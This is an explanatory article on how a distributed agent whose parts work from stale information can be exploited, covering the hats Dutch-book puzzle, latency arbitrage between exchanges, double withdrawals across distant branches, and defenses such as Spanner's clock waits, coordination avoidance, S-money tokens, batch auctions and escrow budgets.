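The comparison is closer if each player keeps their own winnings, a case the 2009 paper covers. A player who offers to sell whenever the others do always makes the losing sale but gets the winning one only a third of the time. On average she loses ½ × $2 − ½ × ⅓ × $2, or about 67 cents. A market maker can recover such losses from its other customers, but the players have none, so they have little reason to post a price.

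### The cost of refusing

At $2, the players give up nothing by refusing, because the trade is worth nothing on average to a player who sees two matching hats. In the 2010 paper, the bookmaker changes this by raising his price to $8/3, or about $2.67. If somebody always sells, he still makes 33 cents for certain. But a player who sees two matching hats would now gain 67 cents on average by selling if she knew nobody else would, so it is no longer an equilibrium for everyone to refuse.

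Everyone offering is not an equilibrium either. If the others always offer, Alice can raise the group's average from 67 cents to $1.33 by holding back. When all three players follow the same rule, the only equilibrium is for each to offer with a probability of about 29%. At that probability, if all the hats match, there is an even chance that at least one of the other two players will offer, and Alice does equally well whether she offers or holds back. The bookmaker cannot be sure of a profit because there may be no seller.

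The table shows the group's average result on this second ticket, calculated before the lights come on. The second, third and fourth rows come from Bovens and Rabinowicz, and the other two follow from their numbers.

| What the players do | Average result for the group |
|---|---|
| Nobody sells | $0 |
| Everyone who sees matching hats offers | −$0.33 |
| Each player who sees matching hats offers 29% of the time | +$0.14 |
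| One player, chosen in advance, offers on seeing matching hats | +$0.33 |
| The players tell each other what they see | +$0.67 |

In the last row, the players turn their distributed knowledge into knowledge they can use by talking. They sell only when all the hats match, which happens a quarter of the time, and earn $2.67 each time. If they reason about one another in silence instead, they can avoid the sure loss but earn only about a fifth as much. If they choose one seller in advance, they earn half of what they could by talking.

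### Where the reply stops

The players can refuse because each of them might not be the only possible seller. Alice knows that if the hats match, others will be in her position. Bovens and Rabinowicz accept that this reasoning does not apply where only one member could be willing to make the second bet, and that the Dutch book then works. They include Christensen's couple among these cases. The trading desks seem to belong there too, since only New York is selling at the old price.

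New York could still protect itself by treating each purchase as possible evidence of news. In an invented example, New York thinks there is a 90% chance that a share is worth $100 and a 10% chance that London has heard news that makes it worth $105. The share is worth $100.50 on average, and New York offers to sell it for $101. An outsider is certain to buy if there is news, and an ordinary customer buys 10% of the time if there is none. In 1,000 such cases, someone buys in all 100 with news and in 90 of the 900 without it. A purchase therefore raises the chance of news to 100/190, or about 53%, and the share's average value to about $102.63, so New York loses money on average by selling at $101.

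If New York raises its price to $103, its ordinary customers may leave. Only outsiders with news would then buy, and they would pay $103 for shares worth $105. New York might have to stop selling altogether and give up its profitable trades with ordinary customers too.

New York can make this calculation only because it knows that its information may be out of date, and roughly how often. The players in the hats puzzle know more, including the exact odds, one another's aims and the bookmaker's whole plan. A player who thought she was alone would see a fair price and have no reason to refuse. An AI system handling a complaint about an $80 order would also have no reason to refuse if it didn't know that a second instance was handling the same complaint.

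Parts that know about one another must also reason correctly about what the others will do. Alice has to work out what Bob and Carol would see in each case, how they would act, and what they would expect of her. The coding agents that Khatua and colleagues tested in 2025 often failed at the easier task of taking into account plans their partners had already sent them. If Alice wrongly trusts her partners to reason well, she may also misjudge when to hold back.

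The hats puzzle also differs in that no player has all the group's evidence. In the 2011 paper, Bovens and Rabinowicz propose that a member should defer only to someone with the same starting assumptions who reasons well and has at least as much evidence as everyone else in the group. No player meets this standard, because none can see their own hat. London meets it when it has heard the news and New York has nothing to add. New York should then adopt London's price, and the only obstacle is that the price has not arrived. Until it does, New York cannot work out by reasoning what the news was. It can only charge more or refuse to trade, and a part that refused whenever something might have changed elsewhere would never trade.

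## What speed and position an adversary needs

The speed and position an adversary needs depend on the attack. To trade on a stale quote, the adversary must reach one part of the agent before the agent's own update does. An adversary can obtain conflicting commitments without having any new information.

### Racing an update

The argument here is elementary geometry and does not come from a published source. London changes its price at noon and sends the new figure to New York in a straight line at the speed of light. New York acts on it the moment it arrives. The outsider is at some other place, X. He cannot learn of the change until light has traveled from London to X, and his order must then travel from X to New York. Two sides of a triangle are together at least as long as the third, so

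d(London, X) + d(X, New York) ≥ d(London, New York),

where d is the distance between two places. Since nothing travels faster than light, his order cannot arrive before the update. He can tie with it if X lies exactly on the line between the two cities and he reacts in no time. Extra relay stations don't help him, because each one adds another side to the path.

A straight line from London to New York runs through the Earth, so in practice both signals follow the surface. The argument still holds if "straight" means the shortest route that anyone can use. In *S-money*, a proposal for payments on networks where signal delays matter, Kent (2018) notes that signals could in principle travel through the Earth. Between points on opposite sides of the world, this would shorten the trip from 67 milliseconds to about 43, so the signal of an outsider who alone could do this would arrive about 24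 milliseconds before the agent's.

The argument also holds only if the news starts at one of the agent's parts. If something happens in Washington and only the agent's London part is monitoring events there, the news goes to London and then back across the Atlantic to New York. An outsider in Washington can send the news directly to New York, where it arrives about 37 milliseconds earlier. The agent can remove this advantage by having its New York part monitor Washington too.

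### Cables, microwaves and thinking time

Few real channels are straight or run at full speed. The best-documented case is the route from the Chicago futures market to the New Jersey stock exchanges, which is about 730 miles long according to *When Finance Meets Physics* (2014).

Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest (2013), in *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York*, measured how long news took to travel from the Chicago futures market to Nasdaq on 558 trading days between April 2010 and August 2012. Whenever the price of S&P 500 futures changed in Chicago, they counted how many orders for a fund tracking the same index appeared or disappeared on Nasdaq in each of the next 30 milliseconds. The delay before the burst of activity showed how quickly the fastest traders had received the news. This delay fell by about 3 milliseconds over the period.

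| Link from Chicago to New Jersey | One-way delay |
|---|---|
| Fastest cable in April 2010 | 7.25 to 7.95 ms |
| Spread Networks cable, August 2010 | about 6.65 ms |
| Microwave networks by 2012 (estimated) | 4.2 to 5.2 ms |
| Light in a straight line | 3.93 ms |

Light travels through glass fiber at about two-thirds of its speed in air, and cables don't run straight. Microwaves travel from tower to tower at nearly the speed of light. If a firm had updated its New Jersey quotes over the Spread cable, a rival with the best microwave link would have been about 2.5 milliseconds ahead, which is hundreds of times the usual winning margin in the London races.

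A slow channel also gives the rival more choice about where to stand. In 6.65 milliseconds light covers about 1,990 kilometers, some 810 more than the direct distance between the markets. He can therefore win from anywhere inside an ellipse whose foci are the two markets. Halfway along the route, he could stand up to about 800 kilometers to either side. If the firm's link took 4.2 milliseconds, he could still stand about 220 kilometers to the side, provided that his signals traveled at light speed and he reacted at once. The ellipse shrinks to a line only as the firm's link approaches light speed.

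Laughlin and colleagues estimated that these improvements cost more than $500 million, including five years of operation. They expected that another $5 million or so could bring the better microwave networks within 0.1 milliseconds of the limit, after which other delays would matter more than the long-distance link.

They also saw signs of activity in New Jersey less than 3.93 milliseconds after price changes in Chicago, too soon for light to have made the trip. They suggest that some programs may have been predicting the changes, or that some firms may have been placing orders in both markets at times fixed in advance. A good enough forecast would let an outsider beat any update, but the outsider would lose money whenever the forecast was wrong.

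Even on a perfect link, the part that receives an update must process it before acting on it. *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* (Lee, Bateni and colleagues, 2021) adds this processing time to the travel time and any clock error, because all three have the same effect on whether copies agree. Borrill cites a record of 13.9 billionths of a second between a trading machine receiving a price and sending an order. Light travels about 4 meters in that time.

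At the other extreme, an AI system might reason for 30 seconds before it pays a refund. If it doesn't check for new messages during that time, an outsider could have up to 30 seconds to learn of a change and act on it before the system does. The outsider doesn't need to be nearby, since a signal can travel to the Moon and back in under 3 seconds. A faster connection wouldn't help the system, because the delay comes from its reasoning.

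### A trading site between two exchanges

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2010), in *Relativistic statistical arbitrage*, worked out the best location for a trader who deals on two distant exchanges at once, for example in the same company's shares in two countries. The two prices tend to converge again after moving apart, so the trader buys the cheaper share, sells the more expensive one and waits. This is profitable on average but not guaranteed, since the gap could widen first.

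The farther a trader is from an exchange, the older the price he sees and the longer his order takes to get back. If light takes a time *t* to travel between them, his order arrives 2*t* after the price he saw left the exchange, and he trades at the price at that later moment. Part of the price gap he is trading on may have closed by then. In Wissner-Gross and Freer's model, each price returns to its normal level at its own speed. When the two prices make sharp and roughly equal moves in opposite directions, the best site is closer to the exchange where prices recover faster. If they recover three times as fast there, the best site is three-quarters of the way to it from the other exchange.

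They mapped the best sites for every pair of 52 major exchanges, using how often shares change hands as a stand-in for how fast prices recover. Many of the sites are in the ocean.

A fixed plan can be carried out without building at the site between two exchanges. Wissner-Gross and Freer remark that the two exchanges "could together emulate" any strategy arranged in advance for that site. A trader at one exchange receives the other's price directly, no later than an order based on that price could reach him from the middle. He can therefore work out what the middle trader would have ordered and place the order himself.

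A real site still has advantages. Exchanges make traders set aside capital against possible losses, and they require less when one position offsets another. A trader who has just bought heavily on one exchange cannot prove to it that a colleague has sold the same amount on the other, and could lie about it. A trusted local agency at the site could see both orders leave and send each exchange a signed certificate. The traders at the two exchanges could instead publish their entire plan beforehand, but they could not then change it in response to local events, as someone at the site could.

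The site between the two exchanges is no faster than a direct link. Suppose the exchanges were parts of one agent and sent each other their prices in a straight line at light speed. An outsider in the middle sees London's new price and orders a share from New York. His order reaches New York at the same moment as the price that prompted it. If New York always processes updates before orders, it can withdraw its old offer in time. Wissner-Gross and Freer do not discuss this extension of the triangle argument.

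They do show that news can travel much more slowly when it passes from one market to the next. In a second model, they place many trading centers in a line, and each center's price moves toward the average of its neighbors' latest visible prices. Gradual changes pass down the line well below the speed of light, and fluctuations fast enough for profitable arbitrage die out before they reach the next center. This is a mathematical result, and the paper contains no market data to test it. If it holds, an adversary could easily outrun an agent whose parts learned the news only by watching their neighbors' prices.

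### The best price at each location

US stock exchanges are much closer to each other than Chicago is to New Jersey. Borrill writes that nearly all of their matching engines are in three towns in northern New Jersey, and calculates the delays between them.

| Route | Distance | Light | Straight fiber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carteret to Secaucus | 27 km | 90 µs | 135 µs |
| Mahwah to Secaucus | 34 km | 113 µs | 170 µs |
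| Mahwah to Carteret | 56 km | 186 µs | 280 µs |
| New Jersey to the Chicago futures market | 1,180 km | 3,940 µs | 5,900 µs |

Suppose the highest bid for a share is $10.00, in Mahwah, and then someone bids $10.01 on an exchange in Carteret. For at least the next 186 microseconds, a person in Mahwah who uses every quote that could have reached him will calculate a best bid of $10.00. A person in Carteret will calculate $10.01, and a person in Secaucus will switch from $10.00 to $10.01 after 90 microseconds. The official combined quote for Nasdaq-listed shares comes from a computer in Carteret, so it is the best price as seen from there.

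The same is true of an outsider who compares an agent's quotes. He sees the gap between them as it appears at his own location, and one of the quotes may have changed by the time his order arrives.

To tell when this matters, Borrill proposes dividing the time a participant needs to decide by the time a signal needs to cross the market. For a person at a screen trading between New York and San Francisco, the ratio is between about 5 and 25. News arrives well before the person could react, so treating the whole market as sharing one moment does little harm. For the fastest machines in New Jersey, the ratio is about 1/10,000, and the order in which messages arrive depends mostly on where the participants are.

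The paper's main theorem concerns moving observers, who, according to special relativity, can disagree about which of two distant events happened first. The effect is real but negligible here. For a passenger on an airliner, an event in Mahwah and one in Carteret could switch order only if they were less than about 0.2 billionths of a second apart. Borrill concedes that all observers agree on the order in which quotes reach the computer in Carteret, and that the practical version of his argument doesn't need moving observers.

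Borrill also maintains that the combined quote is conceptually incoherent, no matter how rarely it is wrong. John Lockwood, a trading-technology specialist who commented on the paper, regards the quote as a way to limit the worst error in a market spread over several places. Borrill accepts that the quote is defensible on this reading, as long as its publisher states the margin of error. The paper also cites quantum experiments in which events have no definite order, but these have no bearing on today's exchanges. It describes the fast traders' advantage as "functionally fraudulent", a judgment about their conduct that physics cannot settle.

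### Two withdrawals at noon

Suppose the bank in the earlier example has branches in London and Singapore, and the customer and his accomplice agree in advance to withdraw the same $100 at noon London time. Light takes about 32 milliseconds to travel between the two cities, according to Lee and colleagues, so at noon neither branch can have received news of the other's payment. Physicists call two such events spacelike separated, meaning that they are too far apart, and too close in time, for light to pass from one to the other.

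A faster channel between the branches shortens the accomplices' window but doesn't close it. If updates take 80 milliseconds, the second withdrawal can come up to 80 milliseconds after the first, and with a perfect link it can still come up to 32 milliseconds after. An outsider trying to beat an update sent over the perfect link would have no window, because he has to wait for news to leave one of the branches, whereas the accomplices planned their withdrawals in advance.

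An adversary doesn't need to be fast, but does need someone at each branch, a claim that each branch will accept on its own, and clocks that roughly agree. The clocks are the easiest of these to arrange, because GPS satellites provide a time signal that Laughlin and colleagues describe as accurate to about 50 billionths of a second.

Kent describes the same fraud with a digital token, a secret string of characters that the user's agents present in several places at once. The issuer will discover the fraud later and may be able to punish it. Kent says this might not deter anyone, because the agents may already have consumed what they received or disappeared with it, each may claim to have known nothing about the others, and a user who wants to sabotage the system may not mind being caught.

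Arranging trades in advance does not work against stale quotes. In the earlier trading-desk example, suppose two confederates agree that at noon one will buy a share from New York at $101 and the other will sell one to London at its current bid. If there has been no news, London bids $99 and they lose $2. If good news has just raised the share's value to $105, London bids $104 and they make $3. If bad news has lowered it to $95, London bids $94 and they lose $7. When good and bad news are equally likely, they lose $2 on average, the sum of the two half-spreads. To profit, they need to know which way the price has moved before they choose which desk to buy from, whereas the two withdrawals are profitable whatever has happened.

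### Waiting for the other part

The bank can prevent the double withdrawal if each branch checks with the other before it pays. London can't rely on messages it has already received, because they describe Singapore as it was at least 32 milliseconds ago, and the accomplice may have acted since. London has to query Singapore and wait for the reply, which takes 64 milliseconds. For a network with many sites, Kent puts the delay at around twice the network's diameter, the distance between its two most distant points.

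The branches can halve the wait if their clocks agree and they report continuously without being asked. When a customer makes a request in London at noon, London waits 32 milliseconds for Singapore's report on what it had received by noon. If both branches have a request with the same timestamp, they use a rule chosen beforehand to decide which request to pay.

They cannot shorten the wait any further without accepting some risk. Lee and colleagues express this as a trade-off, which in simplified form is

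waiting time ≥ delay − tolerated inconsistency.

Tolerated inconsistency is how long the agent allows one part to keep using out-of-date information after a change at another. If the delay between a bank's parts is 32 milliseconds, the bank must wait the full 32 if it tolerates no inconsistency, but only 22 if it tolerates 10 milliseconds. If the connection fails, the delay becomes infinite, and the bank must either stop paying or give up any limit on how long its records may disagree.

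*A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) reports a related proof by Attiya and Welch that if several copies of a record must behave exactly like a single record, using it takes at least half the difference between the network's longest and shortest delays. Congestion can make the longest delay many times the shortest, so on ordinary networks this minimum time rises roughly in line with the longest delay.

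In *Experimental practical quantum tokens with transaction time advantage*, Jiang, Kent and colleagues (2024) tested a token scheme between two sites 51.6 kilometers apart in China's Shandong province. In the ordinary scheme they used for comparison, a customer decides where to spend a token and tells her agent at the other site, and the bank's agents then tell each other what they have received. Signals must therefore cross between the sites twice, which takes at least 344 microseconds. The scheme they tested was designed to avoid the second crossing.

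In their own scheme, the bank sends the customer a series of single photons, and she chooses one of two ways to measure them. Quantum mechanics prevents her from getting accurate results for both. When she later decides where to spend the token, she sends the bank one bit of information, which makes her results valid at that site and useless at the other. Each of the bank's agents can then check a token without hearing what the other has received. The transactions took 304 microseconds over optical fiber, 40 less than the ordinary scheme would need even with signals traveling in a straight line at light speed. The researchers calculated that a customer's chance of cheating successfully at both sites was less than six in a billion.

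### One mind across Earth, the Moon and Mars

In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, a study of the physical limits on very large computers, Sandberg (1999) asks how far apart the parts of a single mind could be. He divides the time a signal takes to cross a system by the time the system takes for one processing step, and gets around 1 for the human brain and 3 for the Internet. He estimates that a mind with human-like thoughts at human speed could extend about 30,000 kilometers, which light covers in a tenth of a second, before the delays began to slow it down.

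A faster mind would have to be smaller for its parts to stay synchronized. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, an essay on planet-sized computers, calculates that a system with a radius of 6,000 kilometers could work as a unit at 25 steps per second. If each step took a billionth of a second, the system could be at most centimeters across.

Sandberg thinks much larger minds are possible if they are built in layers. In the human brain, fast low-level systems do most of the work, and slower high-level ones intervene when needed. A very large mind could have many more layers, with small parts that respond quickly and a slow level that directs the whole. Sandberg does not consider adversaries, but this design would give them an opening to deal with the fast parts long before information about it reached the level that represents the whole mind.

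To see how much such a mind could lose, suppose it has two parts. Each part makes ten decisions per second, in line with Sandberg's tenth of a second, and can pay out up to $10 per decision. The mind owes $10 on each of many claims and should pay each claim once. Confederates present each claim to both parts at the same time. The parts report every payment to each other by light signal, and each stops paying as soon as it learns of a duplicate.

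| Location of the two parts | One-way delay | Decisions by each part during the delay | Most the mind can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite sides of the Earth | 67 ms | less than 1 | $10 |
| Earth and the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 13 | $130 |
| Earth and Mars at their closest | 3 minutes | 1,800 | $18,000 |
| Earth and Mars at their farthest | 22 minutes | 13,400 | $134,000 |

The first delay is Wissner-Gross and Freer's figure for opposite points on the Earth's surface, and the others follow from standard astronomical distances. On Earth, both parts pay the first claim before either can hear from the other, but they hear from each other before paying the second. In general, the mind can lose at most its spending rate multiplied by the delay, rounded up to a whole payment. The loss is larger with more than two parts, because each additional part can pay every claim again.

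Faster thinking increases the loss only if the spending limit applies to each decision. At a million decisions per second and $10 per decision, the two parts on Earth could make $670,000 in duplicate payments within 67 milliseconds. If each part instead had to spread its payments evenly at $100 per second, the loss would be about $7 at any thinking speed. Without a spending limit, the delay alone does not limit the loss, because a single payment can be any size.

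Distance matters much less if the adversary is trying to exploit a stale quote. Suppose the part on Earth changes a price and sends the new one to Mars by the shortest route at light speed. If the part on Mars updates its quote as soon as the message arrives, an outsider who learns of the change on Earth cannot reach Mars in time to use the old quote, even though it stands for up to 22 minutes. If the part on Mars takes a minute to process the message, the outsider has up to a minute to use the old quote, as he would if the two parts were in the same building.

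### An adversary of the same size

An adversary who can present claims on both Earth and Mars is also a distributed agent, and his signals can't travel faster than light either. If the agent's part on Earth refuses a claim or changes its rules, his confederate on Mars will not find out for at least 3 minutes. The confederates can share a plan, but each can respond only to local events and to news that has had time to reach him. Wissner-Gross and Freer's two traders face the same limit when they imitate a site between their exchanges.

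An adversary with one confederate on Earth and another on Mars is well placed to present the same claim to both parts of the mind, because neither confederate needs to know whether the other has succeeded. Attacks that depend on seeing how one part responds before approaching the other are harder, because the mind's own report of the response on Earth can reach Mars by the time the adversary's message does.

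The adversary also has to trust his confederates. Kent assumes that the agents on each side trust one another completely, as is usual in this branch of cryptography. Real confederates might not be trustworthy, and if one on Mars kept the money, his partner could not find out for 3 to 22 minutes.

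## What it costs to stop parts acting on old information

The safest defense against both attacks is to make an agent's parts agree before any of them acts, which takes time. The parts can save time by communicating less, but then the agent has to leave money idle, turn away customers or accept some losses.

### Google's wait for its clocks

Spanner is a database that Google runs in data centers around the world. It keeps several replicas of each piece of data, and one of them acts as leader. To change an account balance, a program must first lock it at the leader, and the change takes effect only once enough replicas have recorded it. Two branches can't pay out the same $100, because the second has to wait for the lock and then sees that the money is gone.

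Locks slow everyone down, so a part that is only reading, such as a trading desk looking up a price, should be able to use the nearest replica without a lock. It then has to check whether that replica is up to date. Spanner puts a timestamp on every change, and each replica records the time up to which its information is complete. This works only if timestamps follow the real order of events, which is difficult because clocks in different data centers never agree exactly.

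*Spanner* (Corbett, Dean and colleagues, 2012) describes Google's solution. Each clock gives an interval that is certain to contain the true time. The leader stamps a change with the latest time in the interval, then hides the change until that time has certainly passed. Suppose a clock reads 100 milliseconds after noon and could be wrong by up to 4. The true time is between 96 and 104, so the leader stamps the change 104. It reveals the change just after the clock reads 108, when the true time must be later than 104. This wait, which is twice the possible error, ensures that anyone who acts after seeing the change gets a later timestamp.

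Google keeps the clock error small with GPS receivers and atomic clocks. In 2012, each computer checked the time every 30 seconds, and Google assumed that its clock might drift by 200 microseconds per second between checks. The drift could therefore reach 6 milliseconds, and communication added another 1. In a test with data centers less than a millisecond apart, the wait took about 5 milliseconds, a complete write about 14, and a read about 1.4.

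Failures can cause much longer delays. When Corbett and colleagues shut down the data center containing all the leaders without warning, reads almost stopped. They took about 10 seconds to recover, because each leader held a 10-second lease and no other replica could take over until the lease expired.

Spanner also can't protect a desk from news that isn't in the database yet. If London records a new price, New York still sees the old one until the write completes, and a trader who has heard the news can snipe New York's quote before then.

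### Rules that survive a merge

If every withdrawal from an account has to wait *d* seconds for messages between sites, the account can handle at most 1/*d* withdrawals per second. Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) calculated this limit from measured delays in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems*. Servers in Virginia and Oregon could complete about 12 conflicting operations per second, and servers at eight sites around the world could complete just over 2. With a six-minute round trip between Earth and Mars, the limit would be ten operations per hour.

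The same paper gives a test for when coordination is unnecessary. Programmers first state the rules that the data must always obey, for example that no balance is negative. Two replicas then start from the same valid data and make changes separately, each obeying the rules on its own copy. If merging the changes can never break a rule, the parts can act without coordination. Otherwise, they have to coordinate. Suppose an account contains $100. Deposits pass the test because they only raise the balance, so if one branch takes a deposit of $50 and another takes $30, the merged balance is $180. Withdrawals fail because if each branch pays out $60, each copy shows $40 but the merged balance is −$20.

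We can also apply the test to quotes, though Bailis and colleagues do not. Suppose the rule is that neither desk may bid more than the other asks. London and New York both bid $99 and ask $101. London raises its prices by $1.50, so it bids $100.50, still below New York's old ask of $101. At the same moment, New York reacts to different news and lowers its prices by $1.50, so it asks $99.50, still above London's old bid of $99. Each desk's change obeys the rule on its own copy of the prices, but an outsider can now buy in New York at $99.50 and sell in London at $100.50.

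A desk that lowers its bid, raises its ask or withdraws its quote cannot create such a gap. The desks could therefore make their quotes more cautious without consulting each other, and would need to coordinate only before offering a better price. This would prevent the sure loss, but a trader with news could still snipe either desk.

Many business rules pass the test, including 10 of the 12 in TPC-C, a standard benchmark for databases that process orders. A prototype that coordinated only where necessary handled 12.7 million new orders per second on 200 servers, 25 times the previous best result. But the method protects only the rules that programmers write down. If they don't state that a store allows one refund per order, the database will merge two refunds without reporting an error.

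### Accounts with one owner and accounts with several

Withdrawals fail the test because several parts can draw on the same account. The problem is much easier if each account has a single owner, because participants then don't need consensus (agreement on one order for all payments). *The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency* (Guerraoui, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2019) proves this, although designers of digital currencies usually assume that consensus is necessary.

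The owner alone decides the order of payments out of the account. Their figure for the balance may be out of date, but it can only be too low. Nobody else can take money out, so any payment the owner hasn't heard about must have added to the balance. If the owner counts $100 when the account contains $150, paying out $100 is still safe.

A dishonest owner could send one payment to some people and a conflicting one to others. Guerraoui and colleagues prevent this with a broadcast that gives all honest participants the same messages from each owner. An owner who tries to cheat may become unable to pay anyone. The broadcast would stop a customer from spending the same $100 coin at two shops, but each shop would have to wait for it to finish before handing over the goods.

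When several parts share an account, those parts do need consensus, but the others don't. The proof shows how parts can use a shared account to reach agreement. Suppose two parts share an account containing $4 and must choose between their plans. Part 1 tries to withdraw $3 and part 2 tries to withdraw $2. There isn't enough for both, so only one succeeds. If $1 is left, they follow part 1's plan, and if $2 is left, they follow part 2's. Managing the account safely is therefore at least as hard as reaching agreement.

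The same method works for *k* owners of an account holding 2*k* dollars, where owner number *p* tries to withdraw 2*k* − *p*. Any two withdrawals would total at least 2*k* + 1 dollars, so only one can succeed. A bank whose branches all pay from the same account must therefore either coordinate the branches or change that arrangement.

### Tokens that are valid in one place

Kent designed S-money for people who might spend the same token at spacelike separated points. In its simplest form, the token follows a fixed path. A user with the token in London must tell the bank's local agent where it should be valid next. That agent informs the agent at the next site, who accepts the token only with this confirmation. The token goes from each site to only one other, so it can't be valid at two distant sites at once. But the user has to choose the next site before seeing prices there, and the bank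 learns her plans.

In more general versions, the choice of where to spend a token can depend on information from many places. Suppose a user wants to spend a token in whichever city has the highest price for some share at noon. At noon, her agent in each city reports the local price to the bank's agent there, and the bank's agents forward the reports to one another. Once signals have crossed between the two most distant cities, every bank agent has the same prices and can work out where the token is valid. If two cities tie for the highest price, the token isn't valid anywhere.

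The bank's check adds almost no delay when the holder presents her token, because her own agents need just as long to learn where the price is highest. The bank's agents don't have to query one another and wait for replies. In general, a bank agent accepts a token only if the reports he has received show that it can't be valid at any spacelike separated point.

Jiang and colleagues describe three problems with simpler token schemes. If the bank checks with its other sites after the user presents the token, she has to wait. If she announces the site in advance, she avoids the wait but reveals her plans. If the bank makes no checks, she can cheat. Their quantum scheme avoids all three. In Jinan, a transaction over 2.77 kilometers of fiber took 15.3 microseconds, 12.3 microseconds less than checking over the same fiber would have taken. The difference is close to the time light takes to travel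 the fiber once. The bank needs equipment at every site where someone might spend a token. None of these schemes protects it from trades on stale quotes.

### Turning a race into an auction

An agent can defend itself against sniping by trading less often, which requires no extra messages. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges hold auctions at regular intervals, for example every tenth of a second. The exchange collects orders during each interval, treats them as simultaneous, and carries out every trade at the single price where supply meets demand.

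Holding auctions at intervals reduces the value of speed. Suppose one firm reacts to news faster than another by a time *d*, and auctions are a time *T* apart. The faster firm benefits only if the news comes so late in an interval that its order arrives before the auction and the other firm's does not. That window has length *d*, so news at a random moment falls within it with probability *d*/*T*. A lead of 10 microseconds wins every race between the two firms in continuous trading, but matters only once in 10,000 times if auctions are a tenth of a second apart.

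The formula also applies to an agent's own parts. If updates between two desks take 30 milliseconds and both desks trade only in simultaneous auctions held every second, one desk will miss the other's latest news 3% of the time. For a mind with parts on Earth and Mars, where signals take at least three minutes to arrive, auctions would have to be at least five hours apart to reduce this to 1%.

Auctions also protect a quoting firm that is too slow to cancel an outdated offer. In the earlier example, the firm offered a share at $100.02, news raised the value to $100.10, and four other firms tried to buy. Unless the quoting firm cancels its offer before the auction, the four firms bid against one another. A bid of $100.05 loses to one of $100.06, and this continues until the price reaches $100.10. The quoting firm then loses nothing, because it sells the share at its new value.

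*Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading* (Eibelshäuser and Smetak, 2022) reviews evidence comparing batch auctions with continuous trading. The Taiwan Stock Exchange switched from batch auctions to continuous trading in March 2020, and Riccò and Wang found that spreads had been lower under the auctions, but trading volume had been lower too. Laboratory experiments by Aldrich and López Vargas also found lower trading costs with auctions. Even so, periodic auctions accounted for only about 1.5% of trading on European venues in January 2019. One proposed explanation is that exchanges make money by selling faster connections.

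### When auctions make trading more expensive

The four firms compete away the profit only if several of them hear the news before the auction. If only one does, it can buy the share for $100.02 and keep the whole 8 cents. *Discrete or continuous trading?* (Haas and Zoican, 2016) models this possibility. In it, each firm learns the news after a random delay and doesn't know how many others have heard it, so it bids somewhere between the old price and the new value.

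The chance of a lone sniper depends on the length of the interval. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four firms has the same independent chance of hearing the news in time. If that chance is 1%, as it might be with a very short interval, exactly one firm hears in time about 4% of the time. If it is 25%, this happens 42% of the time. If it is 90%, as it might be with a very long interval, this happens less than 1% of the time.

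In the model, auctions also lead more firms to quote. On most exchanges, the first firm to quote a price is first to trade at it, so firms at the back of the line have little reason to quote. In an auction, firms that quote the same price share the investors' orders, so they all quote. Each earns less from investors, and there are more stale quotes to snipe. Haas and Zoican conclude that auctions can widen the spread unless they are very frequent or very rare. Budish, Cramton and Shim reached a result more favorable to auctions because the firms in their model all react instantly. Taiwan's experience supports auctions, but evidence from one exchange can't show whether they help at every interval.

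Menkveld and Zoican, who are sometimes credited with this result, studied faster exchanges instead. They found that speeding up an exchange widens the spread only when news is frequent compared with investors' orders, according to *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues, 2026).

Eibelshäuser and Smetak identify a different problem that arises when some buyers have private information. In a version of their example, a firm has two shares to sell, currently worth $100 each, and each buy order is a sign that each share is worth $1 more. One or two buy orders will arrive, with equal probability. The firm would break even by asking $101 for the first share and $102 for the second. If it asks $101.50 for the first, it makes 50 cents when one order arrives. When two arrive, both shares sell for their value of $102 and it breaks even, so it gains 25 cents on average.

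On a continuous exchange, a firm could sell the first share for $101 and raise its price before the next buyer arrived, but in an auction it can't see how many buyers there are until the end, so it charges a markup. The paper shows that these markups persist even under perfect competition among quoting firms. When trading is heavy and informed buyers are common, the markups can cost investors more than sniping does. Letting firms condition their offers on the gap between buy and sell orders would remove them.

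### Speed bumps and refused orders

A speed bump is a delay that an exchange adds to incoming orders. Some versions delay attempts to trade but not cancellations. With a delay of 1 millisecond, a quoting firm can cancel in time even if it is almost 1 millisecond slower than the fastest sniper. But ordinary buyers have to wait too, and the offer they wanted may disappear in the meantime.

A speed bump in one place can also shift the danger to another. Adadurov and colleagues cite a model by Brolley and Cimon in which a delay on one exchange concentrates informed traders on a faster one. A distributed agent that added a delay at only one part might likewise send snipers to the others.

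Other speed bumps slow fast connections to match the slowest. Alqithami (2026), in *Latency-Aware Resource Allocation over Heterogeneous Networks*, objects that everyone then has to operate at the speed of the most distant participant. He proposes a single-item auction that reduces each bid according to how much time it had to spare before the deadline. In simulations of satellite and internet networks, this removed the measured advantage of a faster connection and still achieved more than 99% of the best possible value. The auction relies on trusted equipment to measure the delays, and nobody seems to have tried it in a real market.

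A firm that quotes prices can also refuse orders that seem to come from traders with news. Adadurov and colleagues compare this with updating prices more often. They studied automated trading pools on Ethereum, which can change their quotes only about every 12 seconds. If prices wander at random, the typical change grows with the square root of time, so prices move about 3.5 times as far in 12 seconds as in one. A firm that updates every 12 seconds would have to refuse about 71% of informed orders to quote as narrow a spread as a firm that updates every second and refuses none.

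In real prices from June to August 2026, the figure was 84.5%, because most one-second periods had no price change. The firm also has to recognize informed orders, and it loses business whenever it refuses an honest customer by mistake, just as it would if it widened its half-spread.

Faster updates can also lead to more arbitrage trades. In earlier simulations by the same group, updating every second instead of every 12 seconds increased the number of these trades by 535%, though each one exploited a smaller price difference. The main comparison, however, assumes that faster updates don't attract more attacks.

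### Separate budgets

Parts that divide money between them in advance don't need to communicate every time they pay. Database designers call a version of this the escrow method. Suppose a bank's London and Singapore branches can both pay from an account containing $100, and the bank lets each branch pay out up to $50. If a customer asks one branch for $100 and his accomplice asks the other for the same amount, each gets at most $50. The branches can't overspend even if the connection between them fails.

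The disadvantage is that London has to refuse an honest customer who asks for $80, even though the account contains enough, because some of the money is in Singapore's budget. London could ask Singapore for another $30, but the request and reply would take at least 64 milliseconds. Singapore must subtract the $30 from its own budget before it replies, since otherwise both branches could spend it. Neither branch can spend the $30 while the reply is on its way, and if the reply gets lost, the money remains unusable until the branches sort out what happened. Because each branch is the only owner of its budget, this transfer is the kind of payment that Guerraoui and colleagues proved safe without consensus.

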